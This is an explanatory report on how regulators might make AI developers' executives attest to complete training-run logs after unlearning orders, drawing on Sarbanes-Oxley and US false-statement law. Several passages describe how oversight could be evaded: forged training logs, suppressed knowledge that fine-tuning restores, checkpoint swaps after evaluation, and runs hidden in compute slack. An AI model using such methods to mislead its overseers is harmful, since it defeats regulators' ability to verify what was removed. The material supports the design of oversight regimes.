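# Executive attestation and false-statement liability for AI training disclosures

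## What would an executive sign, and why would a regulator want the signature?

An executive attestation is a signed statement in which a named officer vouches for a document the company submits to a government body. The best-known model is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports. Several researchers and legislators now want to apply parts of that system to AI developers. This section covers the narrow case in which a regulator tells a developer to remove certain knowledge or data from an AI model, the developer reports how it did so, and an executive signs a statement that the report is complete. If something is missing, the executive may face civil penalties or prosecution.

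### What the document would describe

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. It goes in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model is on them, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

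Here *w* stands for the parameters, *b* for the number of examples in the batch, *L* for the error on each example and *η* for the size of the step. The batch affects the model only through an average, which matters below.

A training run is one execution of such a process. It can be the months-long job that creates a model from scratch, or a fine-tuning job, a short round of training that adapts an existing model to some task. Both count because both change the parameters. Large developers accumulate many training runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes portfolios of saved copies, internal research models, preview builds for partners and versions fine-tuned for single customers.

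Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses particular data or knowledge. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into two families. Exact unlearning discards the model and trains a new one on the dataset without the unwanted items. This removes their influence completely but takes a lot of compute. One way to reduce the compute is to split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose shard held the item. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing model, aiming for parameters close to those that retraining would have produced. One such method records how each data point changed the model during training and later subtracts that change.

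Removal documentation is the developer's record, given to the regulator, of how it carried out the removal and which runs were involved. For each run, a regulator would want at least the date, the computing power, the data and the resulting model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of what governments could ask about any current or upcoming run, including its training objectives and the human feedback used. An omitted run is one that should be in the documentation but isn't, whether someone hid it or forgot it.

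The signature is worth only as much as the definition of what the list must contain, and it isn't obvious which runs belong on it. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard machine-readable label for AI systems, on which a developer must state the energy used in the final training run of the released version. Experimental runs and searches for good settings go into optional fields. That seems sensible for an energy label. But if a removal order had the same scope, a developer could lawfully leave every failed attempt off the list, and an executive could honestly sign that the list was complete.

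### Why not just test the model?

Questioning the model is not a reliable substitute for the paperwork, because a model can stop giving an answer while its parameters still hold most of what it needs to give one. Some removal methods mainly suppress the output, so that the model refuses or produces nonsense when the subject comes up. A brief fine-tuning on related text can then bring the answers back. Testers should try that fine-tuning themselves, but failing to recover the knowledge would not show that it is gone.

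Thudi and colleagues extend the point to cases where a developer must remove specific training data. Different batches can yield almost the same average in the formula above, so a developer can look for a batch without the forbidden item that would have moved the parameters the same way as the batch that contained it. Making that swap at every step where the item appeared produces a training history that never uses the item and still leads, within a small error per step, to the same model. They call this forging, prove that forgeable cases exist for the standard training method, and demonstrate it on standard models and datasets. If training with the item and training without it can produce the same parameters, nobody can tell from the parameters which happened. A developer who does nothing then satisfies any definition of unlearning based only on the parameters.

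An AI model can be built from data that other people have lent to its developer. If one of them withdraws their data, the developer ought to take the model apart to remove it. A skilled developer could instead disguise the data as someone else's and deny ever having used the original owner's.

An earlier technique, proof-of-learning, creates a training log by having the developer save copies of the model during training, together with the data used for each step. A checker reruns a step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next saved copy. The method was meant to catch thieves who have only the finished model, and who would find inventing a whole plausible history about as hard as doing the training. A developer could falsify the log much more easily, because it has the true history and needs to alter only a few entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only kind of claim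 about unlearning an outsider can audit is that the developer used a particular procedure that allows outside scrutiny.

This is a strong result, but it concerns only identifiable data points. It may be harder to forge a log that hides a body of knowledge spread over thousands of documents. Logs can also still reveal some omissions. If someone leaves out a run that led to the released model, a full replay should expose the gap, because training from the copy saved before the missing run will not produce the copy saved after it. Replay will miss a run on a branch that the developer abandoned. It will also miss a run that took place after the log closes, unless somebody compares the model in service with the last copy in the log.

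Some researchers still hope to make output testing viable. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions of unlearning based on comparison with a retrained model are generally not auditable, because the retrained model is unknown. It instead proposes a statistical independence criterion for the model's outputs, which recovers the older guarantee if the model also stays useful enough. If such tests mature, regulators will rely less on process records. They would still need to know which models to test, and they would not know to test a fine-tuned copy that is missing from the documentation.

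For now, the regulator depends on the developer's account of the training process, and the developer has a reason to slant it.

### Signature, liability and audit

A signed attestation, liability for false statements and an outside audit serve different purposes, and a legislature can adopt any of them without the others. They are easily conflated in discussions of a Sarbanes-Oxley for AI.

In an attestation of completeness, an officer signs a statement that the log lists every run it was required to list. If a required run is missing, the statement is untrue. Without the attestation, a log of twelve runs leaves open whether there were more. The prospect of signing also gives the officer a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand, which may be the larger benefit, although the signature does not verify the answers.

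False-statement liability supplies the penalty, and a company can be liable even for an unsigned report. An untrue statement usually isn't enough for liability, which also depends on what the speaker knew or intended (the knowledge standard) and whether the fact could have affected the regulator's decision (materiality).

How much an outside audit helps with omitted runs depends on how deeply the auditor can investigate. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and estimate what each could detect, what it might cost and when it would be feasible.

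| Level | Length | Can it find an undisclosed training run? | Rough cost | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | No | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Major runs, if the accounting of computing power is adequate | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
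| AAL-4 | Continuous | Yes, including relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended floor for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An audit at either level cannot find a training run that the company omitted. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, including its attestations about its training processes. Even AAL-3 may not be enough for removal orders, because its sample conclusion covers only runs above an agreed threshold of computing power, and a fine-tuning job that restores removed knowledge can be small enough to fall below that threshold.

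The auditor's incentives are a separate worry. Several proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or approve to assess AI developers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them.

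Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. A regime must therefore either leave some kinds of deception out of scope or require unusually deep access and testing, along with strong disincentives for misrepresentation. Personal liability for whoever signs is an obvious candidate for the disincentive. It is inexpensive, needs no new technology, and targets the deliberate deception that the two lower levels of audit cannot detect. But a prosecutor still has to learn about a training run missing from the disclosure, and if no auditor, employee or log ever reveals it, the threat of liability is weak.

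### Who has proposed a Sarbanes-Oxley for AI?

The most literal proposal is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint from February 2026. According to the paper, AI companies report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for release with no independent verification and no personal liability for misrepresentation. It proposes copying four parts of the US act: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It also proposes two provisions with no counterpart in finance, which would make companies disclose the human-like features they design into their products and stop them from shifting blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. The certification is aimed at claims about what a model can do and whether it is fit to deploy, so certifying training runs would extend the idea.

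Kolt and colleagues come closer on subject matter, because they include information about training runs among the things to be reported. They name misreporting, whether accidental or deliberate, as one of the main threats to any reporting scheme. They propose legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with regulator-approved auditors to help detect it. This is a demanding standard, since a developer could be punished for carelessness as well as for lying. They expect the sanctions to work mostly by pushing developers to build proper internal reporting processes. They also propose safe harbours, rules that shield companies from liability arising from their participation, because fear of liability can make a developer reluctant to report and may even discourage it from running rigorous safety tests. These protections are compatible with the sanctions as long as they cover frank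 reports and not false ones.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

In mid-2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the draft, calls its audit "SOX for AI" because management defines the controls and the auditor attests to them. The commentary also points out that a developer could assess one saved copy of a model and release another, and none of the records the draft requires would reveal the swap. That would leave only the ban on false statements, under which the government has to prove that the developer made the substitution knowingly. The commentary suggests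 registering a fingerprint of the assessed model and keeping tamper-evident records that link every released version to its parent. Such records would also reveal some omitted runs without involving an executive.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill of July 2026, requires the outside verifier's lead partner to certify that the assessment report "does not omit any material information". The developer may not knowingly make inaccurate statements in the report it publishes on each new model, and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A defence of the bill in Fortune (2026) argued that public companies do not get to decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. That argument supports using outside verifiers but does not settle what executives should have to sign.

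Other proposals would not require anyone to personally certify a particular document. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed that companies certify on a public website that they comply with their safety frameworks.

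### A log with three runs missing

In a hypothetical case, a regulator orders a developer to remove hazardous biological knowledge from one of its models, and to list every training run connected with the removal or with the model afterwards. The developer files removal documentation with a log of 12 runs. A certifying officer, the named executive who can be held personally responsible for the filing, signs an attestation that the log is complete. But there had been 15 runs by the date of the signature, and the order covered all of them.

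Run A was an attempt at removal that failed. The officer knew about it when signing.

Run B was a fine-tuning job that took place after the removal and restored some of the knowledge. Only a team lead knew about it.

Run C was the work of a contractor. Nobody in the company's management knew that it had happened.

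## What does Sarbanes-Oxley make executives certify?

The energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted to false accounts a few months later. Their former chief executives said they hadn't known the accounts were false. Enron's Jeffrey Skilling told the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002 that the accounts had been accurate "as far as I knew" and that the company had relied on its lawyers and accountants. Skilling had to approve Enron's deals with partnerships in which its finance chief had a stake, but many of the approval forms lacked his signature. He said they "were not given to me" (CNN Money, 2002). Two colleagues testified that Skilling had received warnings and done nothing (PBS, 2002). WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers testified at his fraud trial, "I don't know finance and accounting" (Fox News, *Ex-WorldCom Chief Ebbers Takes Stand,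 Denies Any Knowledge*). His former finance chief testified that Ebbers had pressed him to falsify the books.

Before Congress acted, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* on 27 June 2002. The order applied to companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and the SEC (2002) listed 947 of them. Each company's chief executive and finance chief had to swear that its recent reports were accurate, or explain under oath what would make such a statement incorrect. Information Age (2002) reported that lawyers warned a false oath could bring perjury charges.

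For 691 of the companies, the statements were due on 14 August. The SEC (2002) found that officers at 16 companies had not certified their reports and had instead filed explanations or other wording. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the procedures "had the desired effect". That seems fair for the 16 that came forward, but the other signatures show only that the officers were willing to sign.

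The oath in the SEC's form covered the latest annual report and the quarterly reports, current reports, shareholder-meeting materials and amendments filed since. The SEC warned in its guidance that an officer who listed these filings individually and omitted one, even inadvertently, might not have made the required statement.

This order required certification only once. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, made certification permanent and required two separate certificates, under sections 302 and 906.

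### Section 302, clause by clause

Signing was not new. Since 1980 the SEC had required a company's top executives and most of its directors to sign the annual report, in the hope that they would pay more attention to it. Congress added specific statements for two of them to make. Under section 302 (15 U.S.C. 7241), whose text appears in PolicyRisk's *Corporate Responsibility for Financial Reports*, the chief executive and finance chief must certify six things in every annual and quarterly report:

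1. **Review.** The officer has reviewed the report.
2. **No untrue or missing material fact.** "Based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Nor does it omit a material fact that its statements need if they are not to mislead.
3. **Fair presentation.** Again based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results "in all material respects".
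4. **Controls.** The officers are responsible for the company's internal controls. They have designed them so that material information about the company and its subsidiaries reaches them, especially while staff are preparing the report. They have evaluated the controls within the past 90 days and put their conclusions in the report.
5. **Weaknesses and fraud.** The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls. They have also disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material", by management or by others with a significant role in the controls.
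6. **Changes.** The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) put these clauses into force on 29 August 2002. Officers could not change the prescribed wording, even in ways that seemed inconsequential. The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report.

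In the second clause, executives certify only that the report leaves out nothing that would make the rest misleading. It can still omit other material facts. A log of 12 runs that never claims to be complete could arguably meet that standard with three runs missing, so the clause would need to be changed to serve as an attestation of completeness.

The SEC took the view that the fair-presentation clause requires more than following generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US accounting rules. A company can apply each rule correctly and still give a misleading picture of its finances, and its officers could not then honestly certify the report.

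The controls clause omits the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge." It covers the officers' own actions, which they can hardly claim not to know about.

The SEC revised the certification rules in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). According to FindLaw, the revision also required companies to produce a yearly management report on internal controls, with an attestation from their independent auditors.

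### Section 906 and the prison terms

Section 906 is part of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 1350). It requires the same two officers to submit a written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. They must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.

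An officer who certifies this knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

The difference between the two tiers is unclear. In many criminal statutes, "knowingly" means that the defendant knew the facts, and "willfully" means that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, a Business Crimes Bulletin article by three partners at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, points out that this distinction doesn't help much here, because an officer who knows that a report breaks the legal requirements already knows that certifying it is wrong. The article predicted that courts would have to resolve the question. Neither tier covers honest error. Senator Joseph Biden, the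 section's main author, said it would not reach people who acted out of ignorance, mistake or "even sloppiness", though courts applying other criminal statutes have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The section 906 certificate is worded more strictly than the section 302 one in two ways. It lacks the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge", because section 906 requires knowledge only in its penalty clause. And "fully complies" has no materiality limit, so on its face a trivial breach would make the certificate false. A committee of the American Bar Association (2003) feared that investors would use both features in civil suits, and asked the SEC to let companies keep the certificates out of public filings. The Kirkland & Ellis partners doubted that anyone would prosecute a technical breach.

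These differences are not evidence of careful design. Biden and Senator Orrin Hatch added section 906 on the Senate floor. The conference committee that merged the House and Senate bills then rewrote section 302 in detail without making section 906 consistent with it. According to the bar committee, nobody explained why.

Section 302 contains no penalty, although people often attribute the prison terms to it. A false section 302 certificate is mainly a civil matter, for SEC proceedings or investors' lawsuits, but it can also be prosecuted if the violation is willful. A general clause of Sarbanes-Oxley treats any violation of the Act, or of SEC rules under it, as a violation of the 1934 Exchange Act, which punishes willful violations as crimes. The Justice Department relied on this clause in a letter that Biden published in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R.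 3763*. The letter concerned executives who willfully fail to file a section 906 certificate, an offence for which section 906 itself sets no penalty.

The letter gives the Exchange Act maximum as a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, which appears to predate an increase. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 3763, Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), Representative James Sensenbrenner said the new law raised the maximum for false statements filed with the SEC to a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison, and raised the maximum fine for a corporation to $25 million.

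Section 302 certificates are enforced through securities law. Removal documentation is not a securities filing, so an AI statute that copied section 302 would need its own penalty clause or an explicit link to an existing offence.

### Why the signature came with controls

A month before the Act passed, the SEC proposed its own certificate, which would have covered only what officers already knew and not required them to make separate inquiries. Because that alone would have favoured executives who stayed ignorant, the SEC also proposed that companies maintain procedures for bringing important information to the people responsible for disclosure.

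Congress also made the officers certify the procedures, for reasons that are only partly on record. *Senate Report 107-205* notes that people had blamed recent corporate failures on defective procedures for monitoring financial results and controls, and presents certification as a response. But the Senate's version of the certificate had no controls clause. The conference committee apparently took that clause from a bill by Representative John LaFalce, and it published no explanation. LaFalce told the House that executives would no longer be able to "evade responsibility for the numbers".

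The likely purpose is to make it harder for officers to plead ignorance. If they have certified that they designed a system to keep themselves informed, claiming that nobody told them would suggest that the system had failed or that they had never built one.

That plea can still succeed, because a subordinate can get around sensible procedures. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, gave Congress a list of 13 controls on dealings with the finance chief's partnerships, including an approval checklist and a review by Skilling. He also said that people inside the company had completely ignored many of them. Officers required to evaluate those controls every quarter might have noticed that forms were unsigned.

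The statute uses only the term "internal controls", which already referred to financial reporting. The SEC wanted executives to answer for non-financial information too, so it coined the broader term "disclosure controls and procedures". These are the procedures a company uses to record, process, summarize and report what it must disclose, and to get that information to management in time. The SEC let each company design its own procedures but recommended a committee to judge which information was material.

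Training runs are non-financial information, so the concept to borrow is the broader one, disclosure controls. In the hypothetical case of the three missing runs, these controls would have had to ensure that the team lead reported run B to the certifying officer, perhaps in a sub-certificate.

### A model attestation for removal documentation

A regulator could adapt the clauses as follows. All the rows except the last come from section 302.

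| Financial clause | Counterpart for training runs | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The officer has reviewed the report. | The officer has reviewed the removal documentation, including the whole list of training runs. | A missing run leaves no visible gap in a list, so careful reading will seldom reveal it. |
| To the officer's knowledge, the report has no untrue or misleadingly omitted material fact. | To the officer's knowledge, every statement is true and the list contains every run that the order covers. | Courts define materiality for investors by what a reasonable shareholder would consider important. That test does not fit a regulator checking a removal. |
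| The financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results. | The documentation fairly presents what the developer removed, how it did so, which attempts failed and whether later runs restored anything. | Accounting standards give the financial clause much of its content. Removal has no comparable standards. |
| The officers are responsible for controls that bring material information to them. | The officers are responsible for procedures that record every run and report it to them, including runs by subsidiaries and contractors. | Public companies already had to keep accounting controls. A removal order may have to create the duty to record runs. |
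| The officers have evaluated the controls within 90 days and reported their conclusions. | The officers have tested the recording procedures immediately before signing and reported the results. | A 90-day window suits quarterly reports. A fine-tuning job can start and finish within hours. |
| The officers have told the auditors and audit committee about weaknesses and fraud. | The officers have told the regulator, and any outside auditor, about known gaps in the records and any attempt to conceal a run. | A developer may have no auditor or audit committee for its training records. |
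| The report indicates significant later changes in the controls. | The documentation indicates later changes in the recording procedures, and the officers undertake to report any further run on the model. | Accounts cover a closed period. A developer can retrain a model the day after the signature. |
| The report "fully complies" with the Exchange Act's requirements (section 906). | The documentation fully complies with the removal order. | Detailed SEC rules define a complete financial report. The order would have to define a complete list of runs. |

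Two features of the 2002 rules are worth copying along with the clauses. The first is the ban on altering the text. If developers could edit the attestation, a lawyer might add "as reflected in the company's records" after "every run", and the officer could then truthfully sign a list drawn from incomplete records. The second is that the SEC's order let officers either swear to the reports or explain under oath why they would not. With that choice, an officer whose company kept poor records could file a truthful explanation, and the regulator would learn where to look.

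### Accounts and training records

Officers who certify accounts rely on rules and bookkeeping methods that predate the certification requirement. Accounting standards determine when a company should record a sale or a debt, and which affiliated entities its accounts should include. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required companies to keep accurate books and a system of accounting controls (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005, *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*). Sarbanes-Oxley put the burden on named officers 25 years later.

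The books also contain a check on themselves. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, in such a way that an equation always holds:

$$\text{assets} = \text{liabilities} + \text{owners' equity}$$

If a company borrows $10 million, its cash and debts both rise by $10 million. If a bookkeeper hides only the debt, the company's books won't balance. Hiding the cash as well makes them balance, but the cash figure no longer matches the bank statement, and the lender's books still show the loan.

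Frauds still get past these checks. WorldCom recorded at least $3.8 billion of operating costs as capital spending, as Lacey and colleagues note, and its books still balanced because this only moved costs from one account to another. The Italian dairy company Parmalat claimed a bank account holding $4.9 billion that did not exist. The fraud came to light after Parmalat changed audit firms. However, an outsider could test Parmalat's claim because the bank could confirm whether it held the money.

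A list of training runs has no such counterpart. Only one party keeps it, and deleting an entry doesn't make any totals disagree. The nearest thing to a second set of books is the record of computing use, kept by the developer's own job-scheduling software or by a cloud provider that bills for the time. An auditor could compare the hours in the training log with the hours on the bill. But a bill shows that the processors were in use, and usually doesn't show whether they were training a model, testing it or answering customers. Suppose a developer pays for 10 million processor-hours and can account for 99.5% of them. The remaining 50,000 hours would be enough for about 260 fine-tuning jobs that each used eight processors for a day.

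Even with better records, two honest officers could sign very different lists for the same work, because they could disagree about what to count as a training run. A job that crashes and resumes from a saved copy could be one run or two. An automated search may train the same model under 200 different settings, which one company would list as a single experiment and another as 200 runs. It is also unclear whether to count averaging the parameters of two models, which uses no training examples, or training a small set of additional parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

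Enron's accounts show why definitions matter. The company had left a partnership called Chewco out of its accounts, which accounting rules allowed only under certain conditions. In November 2001 Enron restated its results because it and its auditors had concluded that Chewco did not meet those conditions. They could identify the omission as an error because the rules defined when it was allowed. A developer that leaves run A off its list on the grounds that failed attempts don't count has broken no comparable rule, unless the removal order contains one.

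## When does leaving out a run count as a false statement?

Lying to a US federal agency is already a crime, so prosecutors would not need a new AI law to charge an executive who lied in removal documentation. But leaving out a run isn't obviously a lie. In the hypothetical case, the log omits a run, but the 12 entries it does contain are all correct.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The general false-statement offence is 18 U.S.C. 1001. It applies to anyone who, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, "knowingly and willfully" conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", makes a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement, or uses a document knowing that it contains such a statement. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The statement doesn't have to be sworn or signed.

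A removal order from a federal agency would meet the jurisdiction requirement. An order from a state regulator normally would not, so a state would need its own offence. Court orders are different because Section 1001 typically does not apply to what parties and their lawyers tell a judge directly during a court proceeding, as the law firm Combs Waterkotte's *1001 False Statements to the Federal Government* explains. If a judge ordered a removal in a copyright suit, prosecutors would have to rely on perjury law.

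A fact is material if it could influence a federal decision. Prosecutors must identify that decision, but they don't have to show that the fact actually influenced it. Feng Tao, a professor at the University of Kansas, allegedly hid a second professorship in China on a form filed with the university. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed Tao's conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the form could have affected any federal funding decision. A regulator could avoid this problem by stating in the removal order what it will use the log to decide, such as whether the developer may put the model back into service.

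Prosecutors must also prove the signer's state of mind. *18 USC Section 1001 False Statements*, a guide from the law firm Burnham & Gorokhov, notes that an honest mistake is not enough. To prove that the signer acted "willfully," prosecutors must also show that the signer knew, at least in general terms, that the conduct was unlawful. An executive who signed under a printed warning about prosecution would struggle to deny knowing this.

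That leaves the requirement that somebody made a false statement or concealed something.

### Why silence is usually not enough

David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 he asked the agency's ethics officer whether he could accept a free flight to Scotland for a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two GSA properties. A jury convicted him of concealment under section 1001, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Safavian* (2008).

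Both sides in that case accepted that concealment is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. The prosecutors cited only general principles of conduct for federal employees, such as the principle that they should "put forth honest effort". The D.C. Circuit required a specific duty to disclose specific information, because a defendant is entitled to fair notice of what the law forbids. It also rejected the theory that anyone who starts answering an official's questions must then disclose everything relevant. The court noted that even where a duty exists, the concealment must involve a trick, scheme or device, so simply not mentioning something may not be enough.

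Safavian's case concerned section 1001, so its reasoning carries over directly to removal documentation, although the ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington. Much would depend on how the regulator had asked for the information. Prosecutors later charged the lawyer Gregory Craig with scheming to hide the extent of his public relations work for Ukraine from the officials who register foreign agents. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, the district court let the charge go ahead because the registration law requires people to complete a form with specific questions about such work. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) contrasts the two rulings and notes that, because the jury acquitted Craig, the appeals court would not soon resolve any difference between them.

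A developer that voluntarily describes its removal work is in roughly Safavian's position. A developer that answers an order to report the date, computing power, data and resulting model for every run is closer to Craig's position, and could face a concealment charge even if no executive signed anything.

A legislature can also directly penalize a failure to report, which section 1001 does not do. The Ethics in Government Act requires senior federal officials to disclose their finances and imposes a civil penalty on anyone who "knowingly and willfully fails to file or report" the required information. In *United States v. Abbott*, the government sought $40,000 from an official over missing reports and won in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The D.C. Circuit rejected the official's appeal in June 2026.

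Securities law similarly distinguishes saying nothing from saying only part of the truth. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage terminals for a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations body capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents, and its share price fell about 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids untrue statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth violates this rule but a "pure omission" does not, even if some other rule required the company to disclose the fact. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth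 to the child telling them he had dessert.

By that test, a developer that files no documentation commits a pure omission, and one that files 12 runs out of 15 may be telling a half-truth. The decision doesn't restrict prosecutors who use section 1001, because it concerned private lawsuits by investors under Rule 10b-5(b), which, unlike section 1001, has no concealment clause. It is more useful to people drafting AI statutes, because the Supreme Court pointed out that Congress had imposed liability for pure omissions in section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. That section covers anyone who omits "a material fact required to be stated", and an AI statute could use the same phrase.

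### True answers that mislead

At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months", which was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, although it assumed that he had meant to mislead. The perjury statute punishes a witness who states something he doesn't believe, and Bronston believed what he said. The Court said it was the lawyer's job to follow up on an evasive answer.

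The D.C. Circuit has applied the same defence under section 1001, and said in Safavian's case that literal truth would be a complete defence to the false-statement charges. But the reasoning in Bronston's case depends on live questioning. The Supreme Court noted that fraud law treats literally true but misleading statements more harshly, because the speaker chooses what to say and how to arrange it. A developer compiling a log makes similar choices, and the regulator may have no chance to cross-examine anyone. A court could therefore be less forgiving about a log than about testimony, though the Supreme Court has not decided that question.

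The Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the question is *Thompson v. United States* (2025), which concerned 18 U.S.C. 1014, a law that punishes false statements meant to influence certain financial agencies and lenders. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, he received a bill for about $269,000 including interest. He disputed it by telephone, saying he thought he had borrowed $110,000. The justices held unanimously that "false" means "not true", so a statement that is true but misleading does not violate section 1014. They left the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false.

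It is unclear how far this ruling applies to section 1001. According to the law firm Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes "Misleading" Statements from False Statement Liability* (2025), the ruling is limited to section 1014. Section 1001 also covers "fictitious" and "fraudulent" statements, and a prosecutor could argue that these words include a deliberate half-truth. A defence lawyer would reply that section 1001 does not contain the word "misleading" either, and that the justices gave weight to its absence from section 1014.

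All sides in Thompson's case agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked, "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl who has eaten 12 cookies and tells her mother "I ate three" when asked whether she ate them all. In context she is saying that she ate only three, which is false. A footnote in Bronston's case has a similar example of a person who entered a store 50 times but says five when asked how many times.

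If a regulator orders a developer to list every run and the developer lists 12 but omits others, the cookie example fits well, because the list would be false in context even though each entry is true. But Alito wrote only for himself, and the Bronston footnote was not necessary to that case's outcome, so a prosecutor would prefer not to rest a trial on either.

### What a claim of completeness changes

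Leaving out a run makes an attestation false if the signer attested that the list was complete. For example, "This list contains every run that the order covers" is false if three covered runs are missing. A prosecutor can then treat the omission as an ordinary false statement, without having to prove a duty to disclose, a trick or scheme, or that a bare list implied completeness. The prosecutor must still prove materiality and the signer's knowledge.

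The signature also shows who made the statement. An officer who signs the attestation personally tells the regulator that the log is complete, whereas an unsigned log may be the work of a dozen people and never have been read by the executive in charge.

The closest real case to an omitted training run is probably that of Eghbal Saffarinia, a senior official in the US housing department's internal watchdog. Federal law required him to file a yearly form listing most debts above $10,000. He left out an $80,000 loan from a friend whose company was winning technology contracts from his office, and a $90,000 loan from a neighbour. The form carried a warning that "knowing and willful falsification" could lead to prosecution (*United States v. Saffarinia*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). A jury convicted him on all seven counts, four of them under section 1001, and the judge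 sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The D.C. Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Saffarinia* (2024).

Saffarinia's convictions show that prosecutors can win a case about items missing from a mandatory list. They are less useful for judging borderline cases, because the appeal was mostly about obstruction of justice and the wording of the indictment, not about when an omission makes a form false. The jury did not accept that Saffarinia had made an honest mistake. Knowledge was also easier to prove against him than it would be against most executives, because he had borrowed the money himself, whereas a chief executive seldom starts a fine-tuning job personally.

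### An officer who would rather not know

If liability requires knowledge, executives have a reason to stay ignorant. Courts limit this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. The usual definition comes from a patent dispute over a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It chose a fryer made for sale abroad, which had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents, without saying that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and found no infringement.

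The Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. The test has two parts:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Recklessness is a lower standard than wilful blindness, and negligence doesn't amount to wilful blindness either. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't.

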